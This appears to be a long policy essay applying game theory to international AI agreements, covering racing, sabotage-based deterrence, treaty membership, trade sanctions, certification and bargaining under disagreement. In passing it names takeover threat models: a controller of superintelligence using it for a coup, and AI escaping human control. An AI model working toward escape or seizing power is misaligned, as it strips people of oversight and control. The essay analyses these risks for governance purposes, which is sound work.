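The models treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to long-term safety. AI companies gain from being first. A catastrophe would hurt their owners too, but the companies don't take into account most of the harm to everyone else, so they may want to race when their country would do better to hold back.

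*The Manhattan Trap* points out that citizens could lose even if their country wins the race. The company, project leader or security agency in control of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage at home as abroad, and could use it to carry out a coup. A leader who expected to be in control might find that attractive, but most voters wouldn't.

Adding more states makes restraint harder. In the worked example, each of two careful states has a 50% chance of winning, but each of five has only 20%. If a lone racer still wins 90% of the time, the threshold for *C* rises from 1.77 with two states to 2.9 with three and 3.8 with five. Each state also has to trust more rivals. If it is 90% sure that each of four rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and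 argues that AI development is a many-player dilemma in which racing is always the better choice for each player. That paper is preliminary and has a single author, and its claim that racing is always better conflicts with the other models.

States may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries see the same risks and benefits. Suppose instead that *C* is 3 in the worked example, and that one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 5%. The worried government would hold back if its rival did. The sceptical one will race whatever its rival does, because its threshold is 7.1. Once the worried government realises this, it races as well. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous.

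Shared research on AI risk therefore has strategic as well as scientific value. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much power a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. American policy in 2025 also leaned toward racing, with a national AI plan that had "Winning the Race" in its title.

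### Threatening sabotage instead of agreeing

A state in the worked example can respond to a racer only by racing or falling behind. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third response, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As *Against racing to AGI* describes the idea, other states would respond to a project to build superintelligence with secret sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on its data centres. Governments that expected this wouldn't start such a project. They could then hold back without trusting each other.

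The threat of attack can deter racing when fear of catastrophe is too weak to do so. When *C* is 1, racing alone is worth 0.615 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 0.5. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time and returns both states to the position they had under restraint, except that the racer loses its equipment. The threat then deters racing if the equipment is worth more than 0.115. If attacks succeed only one time in five, the equipment has to be worth more than 0.46, or nearly half the value of winning. This calculation leaves out any harm to the attacker, which could include a war.

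There is some reason to think a threatened state would attack. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about advanced AI in which lagging countries regularly turned to direct military conflict. This makes the threat of an attack more believable and more frightening.

*Against racing to AGI* raises several objections to deterring rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states that are skilled at them. If AI companies strengthen their defences, the only threat left may be a missile strike. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there, and the conflict could become nuclear. The threat also works only if the rival government already believes it, and a leader who doesn't see why others find superintelligence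 so alarming won't expect them to risk a war over it.

Attacks on data centres wouldn't stop training methods from becoming more efficient or chips from improving. After enough progress, a country might be able to go beyond the current frontier without a large data centre, leaving no obvious target. The paper therefore predicts that deterrence would slow AI development for a time but not stop it permanently. It also notes that racing carries its own risk of nuclear war, and it doesn't assess which risk is greater.

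Sabotage looks like a poor substitute for an agreement, though it might support one. A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Governments would need to tell each other which projects they won't tolerate, and have some way to show that a large data centre isn't being used for one. By then they would have negotiated much of what an agreement on pace would contain. Deterrence could give them time to finish the agreement, but that time would run out as training became cheaper.

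A state can also reduce how much it would lose by finishing second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should build resilience and ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. The paper doesn't propose this as a way to slow the race, but it could make restraint less risky. In the worked example with *C* at 5, a state that expects to lose everything if it finishes second has to be 41% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If both states could expect to keep half the value of winning when they finish second, 20% would be enough.

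## Which countries join an agreement and which stay out

Most models of AI races have two players, but a treaty may need dozens of countries, and each can hope to benefit from the others' efforts without joining. Since the 1990s, economists have studied which countries join international agreements, mostly agreements on pollution. Their best-known result is that an agreement with no outside enforcer may attract very few members when the gains from cooperation are large.

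### Barrett's model

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share a problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) explains why with a simpler model.

Each of *N* identical countries can choose whether to act, for example by keeping a risky type of AI system off the market. Acting costs a country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. No country acts alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but all would be better off if they all acted, because *c* is less than *Nb*.

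Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for the group, while the outsiders choose separately and never act. If *k* countries have signed and they all act, each of them gets *kb* − *c*, so they act only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*. The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number that meets this condition.

With 100 countries, a cost *c* of 10 and a benefit *b* of 4, *c*/*b* is 2.5, so three countries sign. Each of them gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by carrying on, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 6 as a member. If all 100 countries acted, each would get 390.

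When *b* is 0.11, 91 countries sign, but action by all 100 would be worth only 1 to each of them.

| Benefit to each country from one country's action (*b*) | Signatories | Gain per country if all 100 act | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 390 | 1,170 | 37,830 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 20 | 680 | 1,320 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 1 | 91 | 9 |

The number of signatures is a poor measure of success here. The treaty with three members produces almost 13 times as much benefit as the one with 91, although it also leaves far more potential benefit unrealized.

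Large gains keep membership small because they make it hard to believe that the remaining members would stop acting if one left, which is the only penalty in the model. If all 100 countries had signed with *b* at 4 and one left, the other 99 would still get 386 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would therefore carry on, and the country that left would get 396 instead of 390. With *b* at 0.11 and 91 members, a single departure would turn the others' tiny gain into a loss, so they would stop.

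In theory, a harsher threat can keep any number of patient countries cooperating. As in the models of long AI races, they promise to stop cooperating forever after a single breach. Barrett objects that countries would renegotiate after a breach, because all of them would gain from cooperating again. He therefore tests a milder punishment, in which the offender makes amends by acting while the others pause. When *b* is 4, that pause leaves each of the 99 others with 4 instead of 390, so they would rather forgive the offender without it. The largest group that can fully cooperate is again three when *b* is 4 and 91 when *b* is 0.11. Two countries can always cooperate this way, which is somewhat reassuring if an AI agreement mainly concerns the United States and China.

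### How far to trust the result

The model assumes identical countries, a yes-or-no choice, no payments, and no penalty except stopping. Changing some of these assumptions changes its prediction substantially.

In *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012), countries choose how much effort to make. If benefits are proportional to effort and each further step gets more expensive at a steady or accelerating rate, no more than three countries join. But the cost of each further step often levels off when a new technology takes over, and then a stable agreement can be any size. For example, a thorough safety test may be too expensive for a group of five countries, which counts only the benefits to five, but worthwhile for a group of six. The sixth country then has a reason to join, because all six will test thoroughly if it does.

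Karp and Simon conclude that economists have been too quick to tell governments that a treaty must have a way to punish countries that stay out. Laboratory experiments they cite only moderately support the prediction that few will join, even in the simplest version of the game.

Harstad also finds that an agreement has at most three members under standard assumptions, but that its length can raise this maximum. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others give it a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Countries that expect this invest less, so short agreements leave everyone worse off. If a coalition signs a long agreement when most countries join and a short one when many stay out, free-riding becomes less attractive. An AI agreement could work the same way if countries that spent early on safety faced greater demands from others at the next round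 of talks.

### When a few countries hold most of the capability

Only a few countries have frontier AI systems to restrain. If there are three, with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 4 as before, the stable number of signatories is still three, so all of them would join. With five such countries, two would stay out. Having few developers therefore helps, but it guarantees full membership only when there are two.

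Countries are also unequal, and the one with the most to give up can refuse an agreement that benefits the group and so end it. In a hypothetical case with three frontier states, the leader loses 15 by holding back, and each state, including the leader itself, gains 6 from its restraint. Each of the two followers loses 5 by holding back, and each state gains 2 from that follower's restraint. If all three hold back, each state gains 10, which leaves each follower 5 ahead and the leader 5 behind. If only the followers held back, each would lose 1 overall, so they won't act without the leader. To join, the leader has to receive at least 5 from the followers, who together could give up to 10 without ending up worse off than with no agreement.

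Countries with no frontier developer would share the benefits, so they could help pay, but each would prefer that the others pay.

Production can also move to countries outside the agreement, a problem Barrett calls trade leakage. If half of the risky development that members give up moves to non-members, one country's action is worth 2 instead of 4, and acting is worthwhile only if at least five members do it together. Leakage could happen if a developer rented a data centre in a country that hasn't signed. It makes outsiders more dangerous to an agreement, but it also gives members a reason to act against them, as the ozone treaty showed.

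### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals. Nearly every country had joined by the time of Barrett's 1997 paper, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

Article 4 of the protocol sets the rules for trade with countries that have not joined. The original wording, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products, unless they objected to the list. The amended version, also published by the UN Environment Programme, extends the import ban to more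 groups of chemicals.

With the bans, joining becomes the better choice once enough other countries have joined. Let *b* be 4 and *c* be 10 again, and suppose that each broken trading relationship costs both countries 0.1. When 50 countries have joined, an outsider loses 5 in trade. Joining would cost it 6 for the action itself and 4.9 in lost trade with the remaining outsiders, so it stays out. Once 80 have joined, an outsider loses 8 while joining costs 7.9, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders follow. All 100 countries can then remain members, compared with three in the model without trade bans.

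This works only if members would really impose the ban, which costs them trade too. Barrett argues that leakage made the threat believable. If CFC production moved abroad, the members' own sacrifice would be wasted, so banning imports was in their interest. The parties never had to go as far as banning goods that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them. When Russia seemed likely to break the rules, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough. The bans may have violated the world trade rule against discrimination, but by 1999 no country had complained.

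Rich countries added a fund to the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and developing countries had more time to comply. Barrett thinks the payments made the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out fairer, because some poor countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. But he notes that the fund created a second free-rider problem, because each rich country would have preferred the others to pay.

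Manufacturers could replace CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans with other chemicals. Some of these substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), as amended, now limits them too. But people could still have refrigerators, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI system may have nothing of equal military or commercial value to replace it with.

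According to Barrett's 1997 paper, the benefit of banning ozone-depleting chemicals was so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. In the model, *b* was greater than *c* for these countries, so they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. The Montreal Protocol still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. It is therefore good evidence that willing countries can bring in reluctant ones, but much weaker evidence that leading AI powers would restrain themselves.

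### Kyoto, Paris and climate clubs

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which had credible sanctions, with the Kyoto Protocol, which achieved very little compared with its ambitions. Kyoto set demanding, binding emissions limits for a minority of countries and had no penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Barrett complains that the negotiators worked hard on targets and dates before asking what they could enforce.

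Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, although the United States has twice announced that it was leaving. The agreement requires little of its members. Each government announces its own pledge and other governments review it, but none is legally bound to achieve what it pledged.

An agreement that requires only small emissions cuts can achieve more than a stricter one if it attracts enough additional countries. Harstad cites research by Finus and Maus that reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose the cost to each country is the square of its cut. If 30 countries each cut by 10, the total cut is 300 and the total cost is 3,000. If 190 countries each cut by 2, the total cut is 380 and the total cost is only 760. But if those 190 countries each cut by only 1, the total cut is 190, less than the 30 countries achieve.

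How many countries an AI agreement should include depends on how much coordination it requires. Reporting incidents takes little effort and is useful in almost any country, so a broad agreement suits it. A limit on the pace of AI development has to demand large changes from its members, but it could include only a few countries, because only the leading AI countries need to slow down. It would then avoid the problem of the Kyoto Protocol, which left out many countries with large or growing emissions.

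Some economists propose a climate club, whose members adopt a strict policy and charge tariffs on goods from countries that don't. William Nordhaus, who popularised the idea in 2015, proposed a uniform tariff on everything that outsiders sell to members. This avoids calculating the emissions behind each product, which Barrett considers virtually impossible.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that trade restrictions might enforce a climate treaty, but warns that powerful restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements instead. IoD's *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* gives the example of an aluminium treaty whose members would switch to a cleaner production method and buy aluminium only from each other. The article argues that this is less likely to provoke retaliation than tariffs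 imposed by one country, and that richer members should help poorer ones pay, as they do under the Montreal Protocol.

### Collecting what outsiders leave untaxed

Unlike a trade ban, which costs the countries that impose it, the global minimum tax earns money for the countries that adopt it. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 to the tax, which sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

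If a German company makes a profit of 100 in a country with a 5% tax rate, it pays 5 there, which is 10 short of the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If the parent's country hasn't adopted the rules either, a backup rule lets other countries where the company operates collect the money.

The low-tax country therefore can't attract the company by staying out. The company pays 15 either way, and staying out only changes which government collects the last 10. Once enough other countries have adopted the rules, a government that wants revenue does better to collect that money than to leave it for another government. Members also have no reason to exempt an outsider, since they gain revenue by enforcing the rules.

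This design worked less well against the United States. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors and companies from countries that used the backup rule against American firms. It dropped the idea after the other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt those firms. In January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts the tax talks, published a "side-by-side" arrangement that more than 140 governments had accepted. It exempts US-based groups from both the parent-country rule and the backup rule because the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries with similar taxes can seek the same treatment.

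A low-tax country can still charge an American company the missing 10 on its local profits. If it doesn't, no other member can collect the money under these rules, though the United States may collect some of it under its own, different system. The low-tax country therefore has less reason to charge the full 15% to American companies than to German ones.

The agreement survived, and small countries still find it harder than before to attract German companies with low taxes. But the penalty that deterred small countries did not work against the United States, because the members feared US retaliation. The United States would have at least as much leverage in talks about AI.

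For AI rules, a similar design might still work on smaller countries. Members could charge a safety levy on every untested AI service sold in their markets, unless its home government had already collected the same amount. A government that skipped safety testing would then give up revenue and gain no advantage for its firms. The levy would be easier to apply to a large developer with known customers than to a free model that anyone can download.

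### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an approach closer to the Montreal Protocol's. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would check individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

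The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and if a country does not meet them, American regulators can ban its airlines from flying to the United States. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards. A country that wants its airlines to fly abroad therefore has a good reason to comply.

Under a stricter version of the proposal, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law required the trade restrictions. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to get the rules changed, whereas under most treaties governments have to agree before they punish anyone. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left. This could happen because, as in the example with trading losses, once membership falls below 80, each country that leaves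 gives others a reason to follow.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the plan could start with just a few major players, and others would then join to keep access to their markets. Which players start it matters a great deal. If the European Union started without the United States, it would have to stop importing goods made with American AI. That would probably hurt Europe more than any safety benefit could justify in the short run, so the threat wouldn't be believable. If the United States and China both started it, few other countries could realistically stay out.

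Import limits would also be as hard to apply as a tax on automated services, because officials can't easily see where AI was used. Export limits on chips look more practical, because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. Neither kind of limit stops someone in an uncertified country from downloading an open model, although without enough chips they may not be able to train a better one.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect progress on governing military systems to be slower. This narrower scope makes it easier for powerful states to join, but leaves out much of what drives them to race. A government could certify its companies and continue the dangerous work in a military laboratory.

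### Agreements that depend on conditions

A government may be more willing to sign if its obligations begin only when certain conditions are met. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which developers could keep building large models that passed inspection. Public AI safety institutes would test each model that exceeded a set amount of training compute while it was being developed. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to pause the project.

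A country that expects its models to pass the treaty's tests gives up little by signing, and one that doubts the danger may see the treaty as an easy precaution. Either country would still have to accept that foreign officials might one day stop its most important project. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models and say it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

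The compute threshold affects how many countries have something to give up. The proposals reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. A low threshold would put obligations on many universities and small firms around the world, while a high one would mainly affect frontier developers. The threshold could start high so that only a few governments needed to agree, but it would have to come down as training became more efficient.

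A minimum-participation clause instead makes the treaty take effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty in Barrett's model, with *b* at 4, is void unless all 100 countries join, each country chooses between a payoff of 390 and nothing, so they all sign. But if one refuses, the other 99 would do better to go ahead without it, for 386 each, than to get nothing. A country that foresees this can refuse to sign and leave the others to go ahead.

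The clause is more useful where countries would join if they were sure others would. In the example with trading losses, a country that joins 50 others is worse off, but it could safely ratify a treaty that takes effect only once it has 81 members. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. He takes this as a sign that the clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

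A clause can also set a threshold for something other than the number of countries. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. An AI treaty could set a threshold for compute instead. With compute as concentrated as it is now, a threshold of 75% of the world's total would give the United States a veto but not China. Naming both countries in the clause would be simpler and would reassure each that it wouldn't be slowing down alone. It would also let either one demand major concessions before signing.

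### Terms for countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so a treaty on the pace of AI development requires little of them directly. Members would mainly want them to refuse to host developers who are avoiding the rules, report large purchases of chips and apply the treaty's trade limits. In return, they would get some protection from accidents abroad, but they would get most of that without signing, so proposals usually include a benefit reserved for members.

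| Offer | What the country gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Its firms can sell AI-based services to other members | It may have to stop buying from cheaper uncertified suppliers |
| Monitoring by the international body | It can meet the standards without building a technical agency of its own | It still has to enforce the rules on its firms |
| Money | It can pay for backup systems or help displaced workers | Donors may stop paying |
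| Compute | It can run models at home and test them in its own languages | Chips need power and upkeep, and newer ones overtake them |
| Access to advanced models | Its people can use them at once | The supplier can withdraw access or raise the price |

In Barrett's model with *b* at 4, a country that joins gives up 10 and gets back 4. A members-only benefit worth a little more than 6 therefore makes joining the better choice whatever other countries do. Full cooperation gives each country 390, which is more than enough to fund that benefit. When *b* is 0.11, the benefit would have to be worth more than 9.89, but each country gains only 1 from full cooperation. Members-only benefits are therefore most useful where the gains from cooperation are large, which is where the model otherwise predicts the fewest signatories.

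Offering money raises the same problem as the ozone fund, since rich countries may all agree that someone should pay and still contribute too little. Access to models is cheaper to provide, because letting one more country use an existing model costs the supplier much less than the model is worth to that country. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that leading states might welcome benefit sharing because it increases their share of the world market. That motive makes the offer more credible, but the recipient could become dependent on a foreign supplier. A mixture of compute and openly available models would give a poorer country more independence, but would make it harder for members to withdraw the benefit if that country broke the rules.

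Scholefield and colleagues also discuss a joint research laboratory as an incentive, but they consider benefit sharing and trade more promising. A laboratory would mostly attract countries that already have researchers to send. Trager and colleagues' monitoring service may be more practical for the others. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train Kyrgyzstan's safety officials after a 2016 audit, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses.

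Certification might help the Philippine call centre that competes with American AI. If the Philippines had a certificate, a British bank could buy the centre's AI-assisted services without breaking British import rules. But if the centre relied on a cheap Chinese model and China was uncertified, it would have to switch to a more expensive model or lose the bank as a customer. The Philippine government would in effect have to choose between two groups of suppliers. Joining would be much easier if the United States and China were both members.

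Governments in this position also want a say in the rules. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation's board include countries with and without frontier developers. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Powerful states may refuse to join without that kind of influence, and weaker states may refuse if they have no influence at all. Votes are easier to promise than money or chips, but a poor country could reasonably ask for some of all three before agreeing to turn away a data centre.

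## Disagreement over terms and over how AI works

Suppose the United States and China both want inspectors in each other's largest data centres. The talks could fail because each government insists on writing the inspection manual itself, or because one believes that advanced AI may escape human control while the other thinks this is a story meant to slow its own AI development. A compromise or a payment might settle the dispute over the manual, but it won't settle whether the danger exists, and governments that disagree about that may not know what their inspectors should look for.

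### Many agreements are better than none

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that states often see that they would gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to choose, because several would leave everyone better off and states rank them differently. The simplest case is the game about testing standards, in which each country wants its own standard to become the common one. Krasner drew his examples from global communications and thought that power usually decides such disputes.

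Krasner also thought these disputes were more common than the prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replies that states usually face both problems, because they first have to choose among possible agreements and then have to keep the one they chose. He models the choice as a contest in which each state holds out for its preferred terms until one gives in. The state that loses less without an agreement is the more powerful one.

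Fearon's main result is that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats loses many years of cooperation, but also makes the terms harder to settle, because whoever gives in has to live with the worse terms for all those years.

### Two states holding out

An example from Fearon fits the inspection manual well. Compared with having no agreement, a state gains 6 a year if it gets its preferred terms and 5 a year if it gets the other side's. If each government values a benefit a year from now about 10% less than the same benefit today, the extra 1 a year forever is worth about 10 today. A state that holds out for another year gives up the 5 it would have gained by accepting the other side's terms.

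Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to give in. In the equilibrium Fearon studies, each state gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The two rates add up to 1 a year, so agreement takes one year on average. The table shows what happens when governments care more about the future.

| Yearly discount on future benefits | Value today of the better terms | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
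|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% |

These delays are the longest the model produces with these numbers. In other equilibria, one side may give in at once. States that know each other's limits and can compromise usually have no reason to wait, but governments rarely know each other's limits. A state may hold out to show that it can easily do without an agreement, or to hide that it can't.

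Past negotiations give Fearon some support. He cites a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the talks. Another study found that governments coordinating economic policy argued mainly about who should bear the burden. But governments that expect an agreement to collapse have little reason to bargain seriously over it, and may sign something vague instead. Serious negotiations therefore happen mostly when enforcement already looks possible, which may not be the case for AI.

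A treaty on the pace of AI development could fix each country's rank for decades, so governments would have good reason to bargain hard. Fear of an accident would push them to settle sooner. If that fear made either set of terms worth 5 more a year, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would fall from a year to six months. This helps only if both governments see the danger. Fearon also finds that lopsided terms are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. If a leading AI power held out for the best terms it could get, its rival might sign the agreement and soon break it.

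### Coordinating on the wrong model

Economists have studied what happens when governments coordinate without agreeing on how the world works, mainly using the example of monetary policy. Koichi Hamada set out the modern framework in 1976. In it, each of two governments chooses its money supply to bring its economy as close as possible to its targets, taking the other's choice as given. The outcome is stable, like mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma.

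Two countries can usually do better by acting together. For example, each may want to expand its economy but fear that expanding alone would increase its imports and worsen its trade balance. If both expand, each also sells more to the other.

In 1984, Gilles Oudiz and Jeffrey Sachs tried to measure the gains from coordination. To estimate how much governments cared about output, inflation and the current account, they assumed that each government had done the best it could alone and asked what priorities would explain the actual results. Frankel and Rockett (1986), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model*, describe the gains in such empirical work as small but necessarily positive. The gains had to be positive because the calculations assumed that every government knew the true model of the world economy.

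Even experts disagreed about basic questions. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked the teams behind leading economic models to simulate the same policies. *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* (Frankel 1988) reports that an American monetary expansion worsened the country's current account in eight models and improved it in three. Two governments that wanted the same result could therefore disagree about whether to expand or contract the money supply.

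Frankel and Rockett used these simulations to test coordination. They gave the American government one model and the governments of other rich countries another, then calculated what each side would do alone and what they would agree to do together. The two sides could generally find a package that both expected to benefit from. Frankel and Rockett then checked whether the package helped, treating each model in turn as the true one.

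The published version, Frankel and Rockett's *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree* (1988), used ten models, which gave 1,000 combinations of American beliefs, foreign beliefs and reality. Coordinating monetary policy had these effects:

| | Better off | Worse off | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 546 | 321 | 133 |
| Other rich countries | 539 | 327 | 134 |

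Each side was therefore worse off in about a third of the combinations. This slightly understates the risk of relying on a wrong model, because the total includes combinations in which a government's own model is right, and that government can't lose from a package it agreed to. The earlier version, with eight models, also separately counted the 336 combinations in which the two governments and reality all followed different models. The United States gained in only half of these (168) and lost in 156.

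In one case, the American government used the Federal Reserve's model and the other governments used the OECD's. Both sides agreed to expand their money supplies. Both gained if a third model was true, but both lost if any of three other models was true.

Conflicting interests between countries don't explain all of these failures. In earlier work, Frankel considered a monetary authority and a fiscal authority in the same country, with identical goals but different models. Bargaining between them improved welfare in only 819 of 1,210 combinations.

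### How much uncertainty should discourage governments

Counting cases treats every model as equally likely and every loss as equally serious. It also matters how certain the governments are. In Frankel and Rockett's main test, each government is sure of its own model and never learns from its mistakes.

Ghosh and Masson (1988), in *International Policy Coordination in a World with Model Uncertainty*, find that uncertainty gives governments another reason to coordinate, as long as they recognise that they can't know the true model. Ghosh and Ghosh (1991), in *Does model uncertainty really preclude international policy coordination?*, reach a similar conclusion with 11 models. A government that admits it may be wrong tends to choose a package that does reasonably well under many models, rather than the one that is best under its favourite model.

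Frankel also tried a version in which each government averaged the models to form its own view. Coordination then helped the other rich countries in 600 combinations out of 1,000 but the United States in only 200. This is consistent with Ghosh and Masson's result because they looked at the expected gain. A package that did slight harm under eight models and great good under two could still be worth adopting, but it would be hard to defend to voters because it would probably leave them slightly worse off.

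Likewise, a signed agreement on AI wouldn't prove that its members understand the problem. Economists had decades of data, and even those were unreliable. Between 1976 and 1982, when the preliminary estimate showed no growth in American output, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%. Governments have no measure of AI capabilities as good as GDP statistics, and some of the dangers they worry about have never happened.

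Frankel adds that a country may gain far more from better understanding its own situation than from coordinating with others. A government that doesn't know what its own developers' models can do will have trouble deciding what to ask of a foreign government.

### When cooperation removes a useful check

Coordination can backfire even when every government understands the economy perfectly, as Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985. Once workers have agreed their wages for the year, a government is tempted to create unexpected inflation, which makes labour cheaper and raises employment. If it does this alone, its currency falls and imports become more expensive, so it holds back. If several governments do this together, their currencies don't fall against each other, so the temptation is stronger. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so every country gets more inflation and no extra jobs.

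Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose several governments tell developers to make their models secure against theft within three years. When the deadline arrives, each government is tempted to extend it, because enforcing it would take popular products off the market. A government that extends the deadline alone risks having other countries ban its companies' models. If the governments decide together, they can all extend it without that risk. Developers who expect a joint extension will spend less on security from the start.

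The parallel holds only if governments are tempted to relax the rule after companies have made their plans, and companies foresee this. The threat of foreign bans must also have been a real restraint, which the agreement removes without putting anything in its place. If no government would have enforced the deadline anyway, coordination removes no useful check. An agreement could also avoid the problem by fixing the penalty in advance, so that a committee has no power to waive it.

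### Three expectations about AI

Disagreements about AI are more fundamental than those about the current account. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the statements of researchers, executives and other experts into three broad views. Governments that held different views would probably want quite different things from a treaty.

| Doctrine | What it expects | What a government might want |
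|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else | Limits on its rivals, or no deal until it has won |
| Extinction | People lose control of superintelligence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power | A halt that binds every country, including itself |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work but doesn't overturn the economic and political order | Help with jobs, fraud and concentrated wealth, with few limits on pace |

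People who hold the dominance doctrine and people who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will develop. Both groups expect that AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI, which would speed up progress. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the result. Those who hold the dominance view expect the builders of a superintelligence to solve the control problem in time, though they don't think an uncontrolled one would be harmless.

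Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress and no such break with the past. Their predictions range from AI automating some jobs to automating nearly all of them. Some are optimistic and others worry a great deal about unemployment and manipulation, but they don't expect AI to give one country the power to defeat all the others.

These categories describe what experts say, and governments may not fit them. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge between them. A government can hold two views at once if its defence ministry fears losing the AI race while its labour ministry worries mostly about call-centre jobs.

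Governments with different doctrines might still sign the same agreement, as the governments in Frankel and Rockett's test did. For example, two rival countries might agree to a two-year freeze on the largest training runs. The leading country signs because it fears losing control of AI and wants time for safety research. The second signs because it expects the winner of the AI race to dominate and wants time to catch up. The freeze helps everyone if the leader is right about the danger and the research succeeds. But if the second country is right, the freeze may end with two nearly equal rivals and a fiercer race than before.

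### Which risks come first

Richer and poorer countries have also stressed different issues. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, described the split on the podcast *Global Dispatches*. Many Western governments and civil society groups first treated AI as a question of human rights, including privacy, surveillance and bias, while developing countries wanted to talk about access, skills and how AI could speed up their growth.

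When negotiators raised AI safety, some developing countries asked whether it was a way to keep the technology from them. Dwan says they suspected another version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members give them up. She now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk management.

This split is partly about beliefs and partly about terms. A government whose people barely use AI may think that being left behind is a greater danger than losing control of AI. Another such government may accept that frontier AI is dangerous but refuse to help pay for a problem that richer countries created. More evidence about loss of control might persuade the first government, but the second would want a better offer, such as a share of the benefits.

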